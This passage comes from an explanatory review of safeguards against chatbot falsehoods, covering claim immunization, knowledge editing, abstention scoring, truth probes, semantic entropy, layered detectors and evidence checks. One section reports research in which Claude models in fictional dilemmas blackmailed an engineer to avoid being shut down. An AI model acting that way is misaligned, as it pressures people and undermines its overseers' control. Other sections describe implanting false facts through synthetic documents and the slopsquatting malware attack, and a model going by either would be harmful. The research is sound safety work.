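They interpret this as partial transfer, but they don't report how often the untrained model rejected claims in each subject. Without that baseline, nobody can tell how much of the 65.2% came from the training.

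| If the untrained model rejected | Gain in politics and science |
|---|---|
| 30% of these claims | 35 points |
| 46%, the four-model average for all subjects | 19 points |
| 60% of these claims | 5 points |

The middle row is a reasonable guess. If it is right, the gain in politics and science was about half the gain in health, which would be 38 points. But false claims about science may be easier to recognise than false claims about a politician's voting record, and the model may have known more about one subject than another.

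A habit of rejecting claims would also carry over to other subjects, so transfer alone doesn't show that the model learned to judge them. But the gap between health and the other subjects suggests that the model learned something specific to health, unless the health claims were easier from the start.

Raza and colleagues describe their argument as mainly conceptual and say it still needs testing on larger models and more subjects. They also note that fact-checks are scarce in many languages and that people sometimes disagree about what counts as misinformation. The four models date from 2023 and 2024 and rejected fewer than half of the false claims before training. Today's best models probably reject more already, so the same training might achieve less.

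A narrower experiment eventually reached even higher rejection rates. In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave five leading models requests that misrepresented how equivalent drugs relate to each other. For example, a request might ask for a note telling patients to take acetaminophen instead of Tylenol, which is the same drug. Some models complied with every request, even though they had the knowledge to identify the requests as illogical. Better prompts and fine-tuning made the rejection rate nearly perfect.

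These models had already learned the facts, and the prompts and training got them to use those facts. If immunization works the same way, it should help with a new falsehood when the model has learned the truth but tends to agree with the user. It would help much less with a rumour that began after pretraining, because the model has no facts to contradict it with.

### Changing one fact at a time

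A developer can try to change a single fact in a model instead of training it to be more sceptical. Researchers call this knowledge editing. Some methods find the parameters most closely tied to the fact and adjust only those.

Suppose a developer wants to update a model that still states that Sweden is outside NATO. Researchers usually score such an edit on three questions:

1. Does the model now give the new answer? Asked whether Sweden is in NATO, it should say yes.
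2. Does it also give the new answer to a paraphrase? Asked whether NATO's members include Sweden, it should say yes again.
3. Has it kept its answers about neighbouring facts? Asked about Switzerland, it should still say no.

Some researchers combine the three scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low. If an edit method scored 100% on the edits, 100% on paraphrases and 10% on neighbouring facts, its ordinary average would be 70%, but its harmonic mean would be 3 ÷ (1/1 + 1/1 + 1/0.1) = 25%. The lower score is fairer because the method damages most of the facts around the one it changes.

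A model can pass all three checks without using the new fact elsewhere. For example, it might correctly answer that Sweden is in NATO but leave Sweden out when counting the members. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) therefore tested how deeply a model learns a new fact in *Believe It or Not*, implanting 24 false facts, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. One was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

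They then gave the model tasks where the fact was relevant but not mentioned, such as writing the software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also put the model under pressure by telling it that its training had included something false, asking it to find the errors in a text, or having another AI model argue with it for four turns.

| Method | Used the fact in other tasks | Kept the fact under pressure |
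|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Usually | Often not |
| Direct edit of the parameters | Rarely | Rarely |
| Training on many documents | Usually | Usually, unless the fact was absurd |

The direct edits often changed one aspect or consequence of a fact but not the rest. This was a demanding test for direct editing, because each fact came with several paragraphs of background that the researchers had to split into single-sentence edits. They also tested mainly one editing method, AlphaEdit, though they chose it because it was among the best.

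Training on documents worked much better. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, that treated the fact as true. Training on these varied documents worked better than training on paraphrases of one description. Models also continued to rely on the new facts when they reasoned for longer. In one example, a model considered that 350°F was the common advice for cakes and still chose 450°F.

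Even this method had trouble with absurd claims. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law (it follows an inverse square law) used the wrong law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

All of these implanted facts were false, whereas a developer fixing a chatbot would implant true ones. True facts may be easier to implant because they fit what else the model has learned. But many documents may support a popular myth, so replacing it could still take a lot of training.

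Knowledge editing resembles adding a blocklist entry inside the model, since each edit deals with one fact and the developer has to know about the error first. A perfect edit leaves unrelated answers unchanged, so it doesn't correct falsehoods that nobody has listed. Unlike a blocklist entry, an edit needs no matcher while the chatbot is running, but the better method requires many documents. At 40,000 documents per fact, correcting 1,611 claims would take about 64 million, although a developer might manage with fewer.

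### Rewarding a model for admitting doubt

Immunization and editing both target particular claims or facts, so neither is well suited to preventing errors like a wrong birthday or a fake court case. Adding facts to a model may even lead it to invent more falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on new information first reduced hallucinations and later increased them.

A model can instead learn when to answer, which doesn't require a list of falsehoods. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues propose changing how tests score models. A correct answer would earn 1 point and "I don't know" would earn 0. A wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. Answering then pays only if the model's chance of being right is above t:

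1. If the chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).
2. This is above zero if p × (1 − t) is greater than (1 − p) × t.
3. Multiplying out gives p − pt > t − pt, so p > t.

With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model with an 80% chance of being right would gain an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering. With a 70% chance, it would lose an average of 0.2 points, so it should admit that it doesn't know. Most current tests have no penalty, which is the same as setting the threshold to zero.

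This proposal is for tests, but developers use test scores to choose training methods and decide which models to release. They could also use the same rule as a reward in training.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) showed how ordinary scoring can discourage a useful safeguard. They gave four leading models 4,326 factual questions from the SimpleQA test. With the safeguard, each model answered every question twice and gave no final answer if the two answers disagreed.

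| Model | Correct, original | Correct, with check | Wrong, original | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

Each share of wrong answers is the share of correct answers minus the published score with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer. The check eliminated about two-thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude. But all four models would score lower with the check on a test that counts only correct answers, so a developer seeking the highest score would leave it out.

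Stating the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt helped without any training. With a one-point penalty, this raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models became more cautious as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

The experiment didn't train any model with these penalties, so it doesn't show how well such training would carry over to new subjects. Some transfer is plausible, because a model can use the same signs of uncertainty whether the question is about a birthday or a farm in Arkansas.

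Penalties, like uncertainty detectors, do less to prevent falsehoods that the model considers very likely to be true. If a model assigns a 95% probability to the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, its expected score for saying so is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, even with a penalty of 9. If the test includes that myth, the penalty still gives the developer a stronger reason to correct it. So immunization seems better suited to falsehoods already in circulation, and penalties to those the model invents.

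### Narrow and broad training

Research on model behavior gives another reason to doubt that training on a list will carry over to new cases. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas, such as one where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well, which reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. It fell to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this training.

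The researchers then tried a different type of example, in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Training on these examples worked as well on the original test as training on the largest set of test-like examples, and used about 1/28 as much text. It also improved the model's results on a separate, broader audit of its behaviour, whereas training on test-like examples didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. A developer who looked only at the original test would have overestimated how much the test-like examples had helped.

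The quality of the examples also mattered. Before the advice answers were used for training, Claude rewrote each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, only slightly lower than with no extra training.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's released models, had the same problem. It was trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never resorted to blackmail there, but in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first released model to get the broader training. Kutasov and colleagues caution that they worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and that their tests can't cover every situation.

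This research concerns conduct in general, and factual accuracy may be different. A principle such as "don't blackmail people" applies even in situations nobody has thought of, but a model can't use a principle to work out which county contained a particular farm. Broad training can't supply missing facts, though it might teach a model to look for evidence, question a false assumption or admit that it doesn't know.

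The findings suggest two ways to improve immunization. A correction could explain how to tell that the claim is false, instead of only labelling it false and giving the right answer. Immunization uses pairs of claims and replies, but developers could also put corrections in articles and other documents. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents taught Claude the contents of its constitution better than the same material in chat form.

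Nobody seems to have tested whether these changes help with false claims. A researcher could use the same 1,611 claims to train one model on labels alone, another on short corrections and a third on corrections with explanations. The researcher would then test each model on true and false claims about subjects missing from its training and compare the results with those of the original model.

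## Can learned detectors recognise falsehoods unlike those they were trained on?

Some learned detectors can recognise falsehoods about subjects missing from their training, but they can also lose accuracy when only the wording changes. Unlike immunization or knowledge editing, a detector checks a model's output without changing the model. Probes look for signs of falsehood in the model's activations, while other detectors measure its uncertainty or analyse its writing style.

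### How researchers train a probe

To train a probe, a researcher needs statements labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Chicago is in Canada". One of the simplest methods, which Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested on Meta's Llama 2 models, works as follows:

1. Give the model each statement and record its activations at the full stop, when it has processed the whole sentence. The researcher records them at one layer, which is one of the stages of the model's processing. In Llama-3.1-8B, a layer produces 4,096 numbers.
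2. Average the activations for the true statements, then do the same for the false ones.
3. Subtract the false average from the true average. The result is a direction that leads from false statements to true ones.
4. Score a new statement by how far its activations lie along this direction.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 2) for true statements and (2, 1) for false ones. The direction would be the difference between the averages, (2, 1), and the midpoint would be (3, 1.5). A new statement at (5, 1) is (2, −0.5) away from the midpoint, so its score is 2 × 2 + 1 × (−0.5) = 3.5. The score is positive, so the probe classifies the statement as true.

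Researchers usually judge probes by their AUC (also called AUROC), which here measures how often a true statement scores higher than a false one. If two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the true statement scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and an AUC near zero means the probe scores false statements above true ones almost every time.

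### What unfamiliar wording does to probes

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained over 2,000 probes on ten models to test whether the separation between true and false holds when the wording changes. They used simple true or false statements and answers to questions from three benchmarks, including TruthfulQA. They also asked the models directly whether each statement was correct and compared the probabilities they gave to the two possible replies.

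They altered the statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, inserting negations, translating them into French and Spanish, or rearranging them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"). They then measured how unfamiliar the new wording was by its perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text hard to predict. To calculate it, take the probability that the model gave to each word or word fragment, average the logarithms, reverse the sign and undo the logarithm:

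perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A text of two words with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if the model had been choosing between four equally likely words each time. As a check, Haller and colleagues compared perplexity with word counts from the public training text of one of the models. Statements with higher perplexity tended to contain rarer phrases.

On the simple statements, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B before any alterations. The AUC then fell as perplexity rose. The pattern for the probe with a small neural network was:

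| Alteration | Higher perplexity? | Effect on AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, punctuation, Yoda's word order | Yes | Fell roughly in line with perplexity |
| Translation | No | Fell more than perplexity would suggest |
| Negation | No | Almost none |

Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered set of statements, so the probe for misspelled sentences had learned from misspelled sentences. The drop in performance therefore suggests that the model itself separates true from false less clearly when the wording is odd. A probe trained on clean text and then used on messy text would probably show a larger drop. The drop for translated statements may be overstated, because a machine translated them and some of its mistakes could have made true statements false.

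Even on only the benchmark questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly, the AUC fell about as quickly as on the full benchmark, though it started higher. Nor was the AUC consistently more robust on subjects that seemed more familiar from training, so adding more training text may not solve the problem.

For a given rise in perplexity, the probes for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, dropped the most in performance, while those for Google's Gemma-3 4B hardly dropped at all. On the simple statements, however, asking the 70B model directly was more robust than asking the 8B model. A probe that starts near chance (0.5) can't drop much further, so a small drop doesn't always mean that it is robust. Haller and colleagues therefore left out their smallest Llama model, which started at 0.59, when they compared model sizes.

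They also acknowledge that some alterations, such as putting a punctuation mark after every five characters, are artificial. They did not test ordinary paraphrases, which are harder to produce in large numbers without changing the meaning. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) did test them, on five models trained to answer questions wrongly. A probe that separated honest from dishonest models almost perfectly on the original questions, with an AUC of at least 0.9997, scored between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases. Replacing a few words lowered the AUC about as much as translating a question into another language and back. However, deliberately training a model to give wrong answers may produce activations unlike those behind ordinary mistakes.

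### Evidence for a shared truth direction

Other experiments suggest that probes can detect something more general than wording. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements comparing two numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and tested them on statements about an almost unrelated subject, the meaning of Spanish words. On the larger Llama 2 models, the probes were more than 95% accurate.

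The truth probes must have picked up something other than how likely a sentence is. True sentences are often more likely than false ones, but negation can reverse this. The most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark trained a probe on likely and unlikely text, and it did worse than chance on some sets where the likelier statements tended to be false.

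The researchers also tested whether adding the truth direction to a model's activations while it processed a false statement would make it label the statement true. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treated the false statement like a true one, the direction from a probe trained on statements about cities scored 0.85 on statements about Spanish words. The reverse test, subtracting the direction while the model processed true statements, scored 0.97. So this model used the direction, or something closely related to it, when judging statements.

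Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked how much of this a program could achieve from the wording alone. The program saw only short sequences of letters and words. On the number comparisons it was 97 to 99% accurate, presumably because a sentence that begins "Ninety-eight is larger than" is nearly always true. A probe trained and tested on those sentences therefore proves very little. But the program couldn't carry what it had learned over to another subject, whereas the probes could:

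| Training statements | Test statements | Wording alone | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | Spanish words | 49% | 97% |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Spanish words, with "not" | 50% | 96–99% |

These results are compatible with those of Haller and colleagues, because a probe can work on new subjects and still do badly on strange sentences about a familiar one. Marks and Tegmark changed the subject but kept the sentences short, clear and correctly spelled, whereas Haller and colleagues kept the subject and made the sentences strange.

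### Where probes fail

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that whether a probe trained on sentences without "not" works on sentences with "not" depends on the layer. In early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUC near zero on sentences with "not", meaning it nearly always ranked false ones as more likely to be true than true ones. In the middle layers it classified them well. The probe was already almost perfect on sentences without "not" by the fourth layer, so a developer who tested only those sentences could easily choose a layer where it fails on sentences with "not".

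The probes generalised less well on counting. One test statement was "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on similar statements about two cities had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five, although a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did much worse on sums with two or three. The four models had at most about 9 billion parameters, so larger models might do better.

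In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of falsehoods on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained probes on definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics, and a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. The probes failed when the model gave in to a user. The model first answered a science or maths question, then saw it again with a note from a supposed expert who preferred a different answer. Sometimes the model switched its answer, and the probes detected these switches with an AUC of about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

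When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the types together, it did well on every type, including the switched answers. They conclude that a general truth direction exists but that training on a single type often fails to find it. So a developer doesn't need to give the probe an example of every false claim, but may need to think of every type of falsehood and provide examples of each.

A probe also can't be expected to correct errors the model has learned. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, so they couldn't tell whether their probes detected truth or common belief. If a model has learned the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, its activations for that claim may well look like those for a true one.

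A detector with a high AUC can still miss many false statements. *Social Priors* (2026) trained a truth probe on the model Qwen3-32B and applied it, unchanged, to 15 further-trained versions of the model. The median AUC on 200 new statements was 0.96, so the probe still worked after the extra training. But when the threshold allowed 1% false positives, the probe detected a median of only 50% of false statements. If 1% of a chatbot's answers were false, about a third of the answers flagged by such a probe would be false.

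### How semantic entropy works

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. The method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), has four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with the usual randomness in its choice of words.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Another language model makes this judgement.
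3. Calculate each group's share of the answers.
4. Multiply each share by its natural logarithm, add up the results and reverse the sign.

entropy = −Σ p ln p

Suppose the ten answers fall into groups of 5, 3 and 2. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03 nats, the unit for entropy with natural logarithms. The entropy can range from 0, when all ten answers agree, to ln 10, or about 2.3, when all ten differ.

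Grouping by meaning is the important step because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are different strings, and a method that compared words would treat a model as uncertain even if it gave the right answer every time. But the grouping can go wrong. When the researchers asked when a television service had started, some answers gave the year and others the full date. The system put them in different groups and flagged the answer, although they didn't contradict each other.

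The main version of the method also weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. Counting answers worked about as well, and it lets someone check a chatbot without access to those probabilities. For a long answer, such as a biography, the system first splits the text into claims. For each claim, a language model writes questions that the claim would answer, and the original model answers them several times.

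### What semantic entropy catches

Semantic entropy doesn't learn from labelled falsehoods, so it isn't tied to the subjects of a training set. Farquhar and colleagues tested it with six models on trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and maths problems. They compared it with a classifier, similar to a probe, that was trained on the models' activations to predict whether an answer was correct. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for the classifier. The classifier did even worse when its training questions came from a different collection than the test questions.

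That is some of the best evidence for a detector that works on new subjects. But with a score of 0.79, a wrong answer would look more certain than a right one in about one pair in five. The test also counted every wrong answer, including consistent errors that the method isn't designed to find.

Like other signs of uncertainty, semantic entropy works best on invented falsehoods. A model that doesn't know the county in *Loveless v. Diehl* may name several different ones, which gives high entropy. But if it repeats the knuckle-cracking myth all ten times, the entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers.

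A model's inventions can also become consistent, because a false statement becomes part of the text the model continues from, and later inventions may follow naturally from it. For example, a model that has made up a court case may then make up a judge and a date for it. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured semantic entropy for unsupported claims in long answers from four small Qwen models. It was 28 to 34% lower for claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a run. There were 10,900 of these follow-on claims and 2,858 first claims.

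Chakrabarti's entropy figures cover only unsupported claims, so they don't show how many the detector would have missed at a given threshold. They do suggest that the first alarm in a long answer deserves particular attention. A system could stop there and check the facts, instead of relying on a separate alarm for each invented claim that follows.

### Newer uncertainty detectors

Later methods are designed to use more of the information in the answers. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes some that measure how similar the answers are, which could help with cases like the year and the full date. Others use patterns in the probabilities of successive words. The paper combines evidence from words and meanings, but notes that hallucinations a model repeats with confidence remain hard to identify.

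Comparing these methods is difficult because researchers test them on different models, questions and settings. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested 16 detectors, including semantic entropy and several that use activations, under the same conditions on 17 datasets covering questions, summaries, computer code and the use of software tools. How well a detector worked depended on the task and the model. Detectors with access to a model's internals could do better, but not reliably.

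A developer therefore can't assume that a detector that does well on trivia will do well on summaries. Detection also takes computing time, and Li and colleagues found that gathering the evidence often took most of it. Semantic entropy, for instance, needs ten extra answers to each question before it can flag an answer, so it may be more practical for medical or legal questions than for every message.

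### Detectors that judge style

A style-based detector usually learns from news articles labelled real or fake. If the fake ones contain more emotional language, exclamation marks or vague sources, the detector can use those features to recognise a fake story about an event it has never seen. This generalization works only while false stories keep the same style.

The same myth could appear as "SHOCKING: what doctors won't tell you about cracking your knuckles!" or as "Habitual knuckle cracking is associated with an increased risk of arthritis." The second sounds like a medical journal but is no more accurate. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* cites earlier research in which rewriting fake articles in the neutral style of a respected newspaper, for a few cents each, reduced detectors' F1 scores by up to about 38%. In the paper's own tests, language models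 judging the rewritten articles became confidently wrong, so a developer couldn't fix the problem by ignoring low-confidence verdicts.

Rewriting can also cause false positives. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* describes detectors that classified true news as fake after a language model had paraphrased it. The same detectors caught fake news more easily when a language model had written it. But *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) cites studies in which misinformation from language models was harder to detect than misinformation from people. The detectors and articles differed, but in both cases accuracy depended on whether a person or a language model had written the text, which has no bearing on whether the text is true.

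This is a serious weakness when checking a chatbot, because its true and false answers are written in much the same style. A detector will flag many true answers if it associates that style with fake news, or pass nearly everything if it associates the style with good journalism.

### How the losses compare with those of list matchers

Learned detectors also depend on surface form, so replacing blocklists with them doesn't avoid the problem of rewording. Some matchers that compare meanings handled rewording better than many of these detectors. The strongest matcher lost at most 2.4 points on any edit to one collection of tweets. But the scores aren't directly comparable, because matching tests measure ranking, while an AUC measures how well a detector separates true from false.

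| Safeguard | Change in wording that can defeat it | What it tends to miss in any wording |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-match list | Almost any | Everything unlisted |
| Matcher by meaning | Changed names, unfamiliar kinds of text | Everything unlisted |
| Probe | Typos, odd word order, translation | Myths the model has learned |
| Semantic entropy | Answers that differ only in detail (false alarms) | Errors the model repeats consistently |
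| Style-based detector | A neutral rewrite | Honest mistakes in ordinary prose |

Some repairs that help matchers might also help probes. A developer could correct a statement's spelling, put it in a standard form or translate it into English before running the probe. Chatbots rarely make typos, so translation is probably the most useful of these for checking their answers, though a careless translation could introduce errors. Haller and colleagues didn't test such repairs.

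A single miss is still easier to fix with a blocklist. If the list misses a French version of a claim, someone can add another entry, but a probe has to be retrained on new French examples, both true and false, and may still miss that sentence.

But a probe or semantic entropy has some chance of catching an error that nobody has listed. To measure that chance fairly, a developer should test the detector on subjects missing from its training data, with each statement in several wordings and languages. Testing new subjects only in plain English would have made the probes look much more reliable than they are.

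## How can lists and learned safeguards be combined?

A developer can run several safeguards in sequence, so that each one deals only with what the earlier ones left unsettled. A chatbot's answer might go through these steps:

1. Split the answer into single claims.
2. Compare each claim with the catalogue, by normalised string and then by meaning. If it matches an entry, give the model the correction to use, as NewsGuard's system did.
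3. Run a learned detector, such as a probe or semantic entropy, on the claims that match nothing.
4. Check the claims that the detector flags against evidence, such as a reference collection or a web search.
5. Keep a claim if the evidence supports it and correct it if the evidence refutes it. If the evidence settles nothing, remove the claim, tell the user it is unconfirmed, or ask a person to review it.

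*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) recommends a similar sequence, in which a claim of unknown status never counts as supported. The harm such a claim could cause affects what the system does with it, but not its status.

Running checks in sequence also saves money because the expensive ones run on fewer claims. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), the cheapest detector settled 57% of cases, and running the detectors in sequence cost about 72% as much as running all of them on every case.

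### What the layers catch together

Suppose the list catches 22% of a chatbot's falsehoods, as in the earlier illustration, and the detector catches 60% of the remaining 78%. The detector adds 0.78 × 0.60 ≈ 47% of all falsehoods, so together they catch about 69%.

When a list and a detector are used together, their false alarms also add up. The table assumes a million answers, of which 1% are false. The list flags one true answer in 100,000, and the detector flags 2% of true answers. The last row adds an evidence check on the answers the detector flags. This check confirms 90% of the false ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones.

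| Safeguard | False answers caught | True answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | 2,200 | 10 | 99.5% |
| Detector, on the rest | 4,680 | 19,800 | 19% |
| Both | 6,880 | 19,810 | 26% |
| Both, with evidence check | 6,412 | 1,000 | 87% |

The evidence check removes about 95% of the false alarms, but the share of falsehoods caught falls from 69% to 64% because the check clears some false answers. The check needs to run on only about 24,500 answers instead of a million.

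The table leaves out answers that the evidence can't settle. *HALLMARK* (2026) shows how much these can matter in a system for finding invented references. A lookup tool checks each reference, and a language model with search tools investigates the uncertain ones. When the system treated every reference still unresolved as invented, it caught 99.0% of the invented references and wrongly flagged just under 4% of the real ones, with either of two language models. Leaving unresolved references unflagged would reduce false alarms but miss more invented references.

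### When two layers miss the same errors

The 69% figure assumes that the detector does as well on falsehoods the list missed as on falsehoods in general. If the detector catches 60% of all falsehoods, the combined figure could be anywhere from 60%, if the detector catches everything the list does, to 82%, if the two never catch the same falsehood.

The next table uses the earlier made-up mix of 30% circulating and 70% invented falsehoods. Each detector catches about 60% overall.

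| Detector | Circulating caught | Invented caught | Total with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches mostly invented falsehoods | 10% | 81% | 79% |
| Catches both types equally | 60% | 60% | 69% |
| Catches mostly circulating falsehoods | 95% | 45% | 61% |

An uncertainty detector could resemble the first row, because it is weakest on common myths, which a list can cover. A detector trained on the catalogue's own entries could resemble the last row and add much less.

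*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) measured how much two detectors overlapped, one using GPT-4o as a judge and the other using retrieval. The researchers planted 346 errors in the work of four AI agents that in turn researched, analysed, wrote and reviewed a text.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Retrieval | Either one | Either one, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first agent | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
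| After the last agent | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% | 83.8% |

At first, the two detectors' misses were almost exactly independent, as the arithmetic assumes. By the end, both detectors missed the same 82 errors, when about 56 would be expected if their misses were independent. The later agents had worked the false figures into a narrative, which probably made the same errors harder for both detectors to spot.

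Adding more language models as judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By a standard formula, those ten judges are equivalent to 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, while almost no such items would be expected if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found stronger correlations among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so a developer can't avoid correlated errors just by choosing the most accurate models.

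Shared blind spots limit how many errors any number of judges can catch, a problem that *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses mathematically. Suppose 10% of errors fool every judge, and each judge independently misses a random tenth of the remaining errors. One judge would miss 19% of all errors, and three judges together would still miss just over 10%. If the judges had the same 19% miss rate but no shared blind spots, three together would miss only 0.7%.

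A check that doesn't use a language model is less likely to share the blind spots of the model it checks. In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026), the software company FlowX.AI describes checks that look for an extracted amount in the original document and test whether an invoice's items add up to its total.

### Checking claims against evidence

Evidence checking is a third way to prevent false statements. It can catch an error that nobody has listed if the checker finds a source that settles the question and interprets that source correctly.

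DeVerna and colleagues compared web search with a curated database of fact-checks, using models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Each model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or reply that it didn't have enough information. The table shows macro F1, here on a scale from 0 to 1. For the last column, the models also received six summaries from the database.

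| Model | Type | Without the database | With the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Standard | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o Search | Web search | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| o1 | Reasoning | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Standard | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Standard | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Web search | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | Standard | 0.20 | 0.84 |
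| Llama 3.2 3B | Standard | 0.14 | 0.38 |

The scores from memory are lower than they would be on a true-or-false test, because a model got no credit for rating a "Pants on Fire" claim "False". Reasoning helped only a little. Web search helped GPT-4o a lot, but 46% of the search version's answers linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim, so it had often found the published verdict. The Gemini models almost never cited a page.

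The database contained PolitiFact's verdict on every claim in the test, and the right summary was among the six in 98% of cases. The high scores therefore show that models can use a catalogue well once a matcher has found the entry, but not that they can judge a new claim. When the right summary was missing, the models often gave a rating anyway instead of reporting that they lacked information.

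Checkers do worse when they have to find the evidence themselves. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) cites accuracies of 54.2 to 72.8% for AI agents that retrieved their own evidence, and over 81.6% for agents given evidence chosen by people. Simple facts are easier to check. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), search raised one model's accuracy from 55.7% to 97.5% on claims about facts such as which club a footballer plays for.

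*CLAIMGATE* (2026) tested a checker of spoken legal and medical claims that could also answer "not covered". It correctly judged 80.1% of 141 claims and made 5 serious errors, compared with 20 when the same model had no evidence. Most of its other errors were unnecessary "not covered" answers, often because the search had missed the relevant passage.

The checker's accuracy also depended on its instructions. When the model gave its verdict directly, it made 13 serious errors, mostly by calling true claims false. It made five when told to restate the claim and quote the source first. An additional layer can also make a system worse, as the researchers found when they asked the model to confirm each "contradicted" verdict. They abandoned this step because it discarded most of the correct ones.

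The number of sources that agree can also mislead a checker. The Pravda network publishes thousands of articles making the same claim, and a checker that counted each as separate evidence could conclude that the claim was true. *GauntletScore* (2026) describes a checker that counts evidence with a shared origin only once.

### Checking package names against a registry

For some invented falsehoods, the evidence check can be a simple allowlist. Programmers download ready-made code, called packages, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes write code that requires a nonexistent package. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker can register the invented name, upload malware under it, and wait for someone to install it.

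Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the package references from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open models were to packages that did not exist. The samples included 205,474 different invented names. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the test on five newer models and found rates between 3.6% and 5.0%.

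A program can look up every package name in the registry before it installs anything. If the registry has no such package, the name is invented or wrong, so this check doesn't require a list of false names. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes monitoring package names while the model is still writing.

Even this allowlist can raise false alarms. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper used 2025 package lists that lacked some newer packages. They also counted correct code as wrong when a package's name differed from the name programmers use for it in code. Rechecking the names against the live registries and fixing these mistakes lowered every model's measured error rate by about a fifth.

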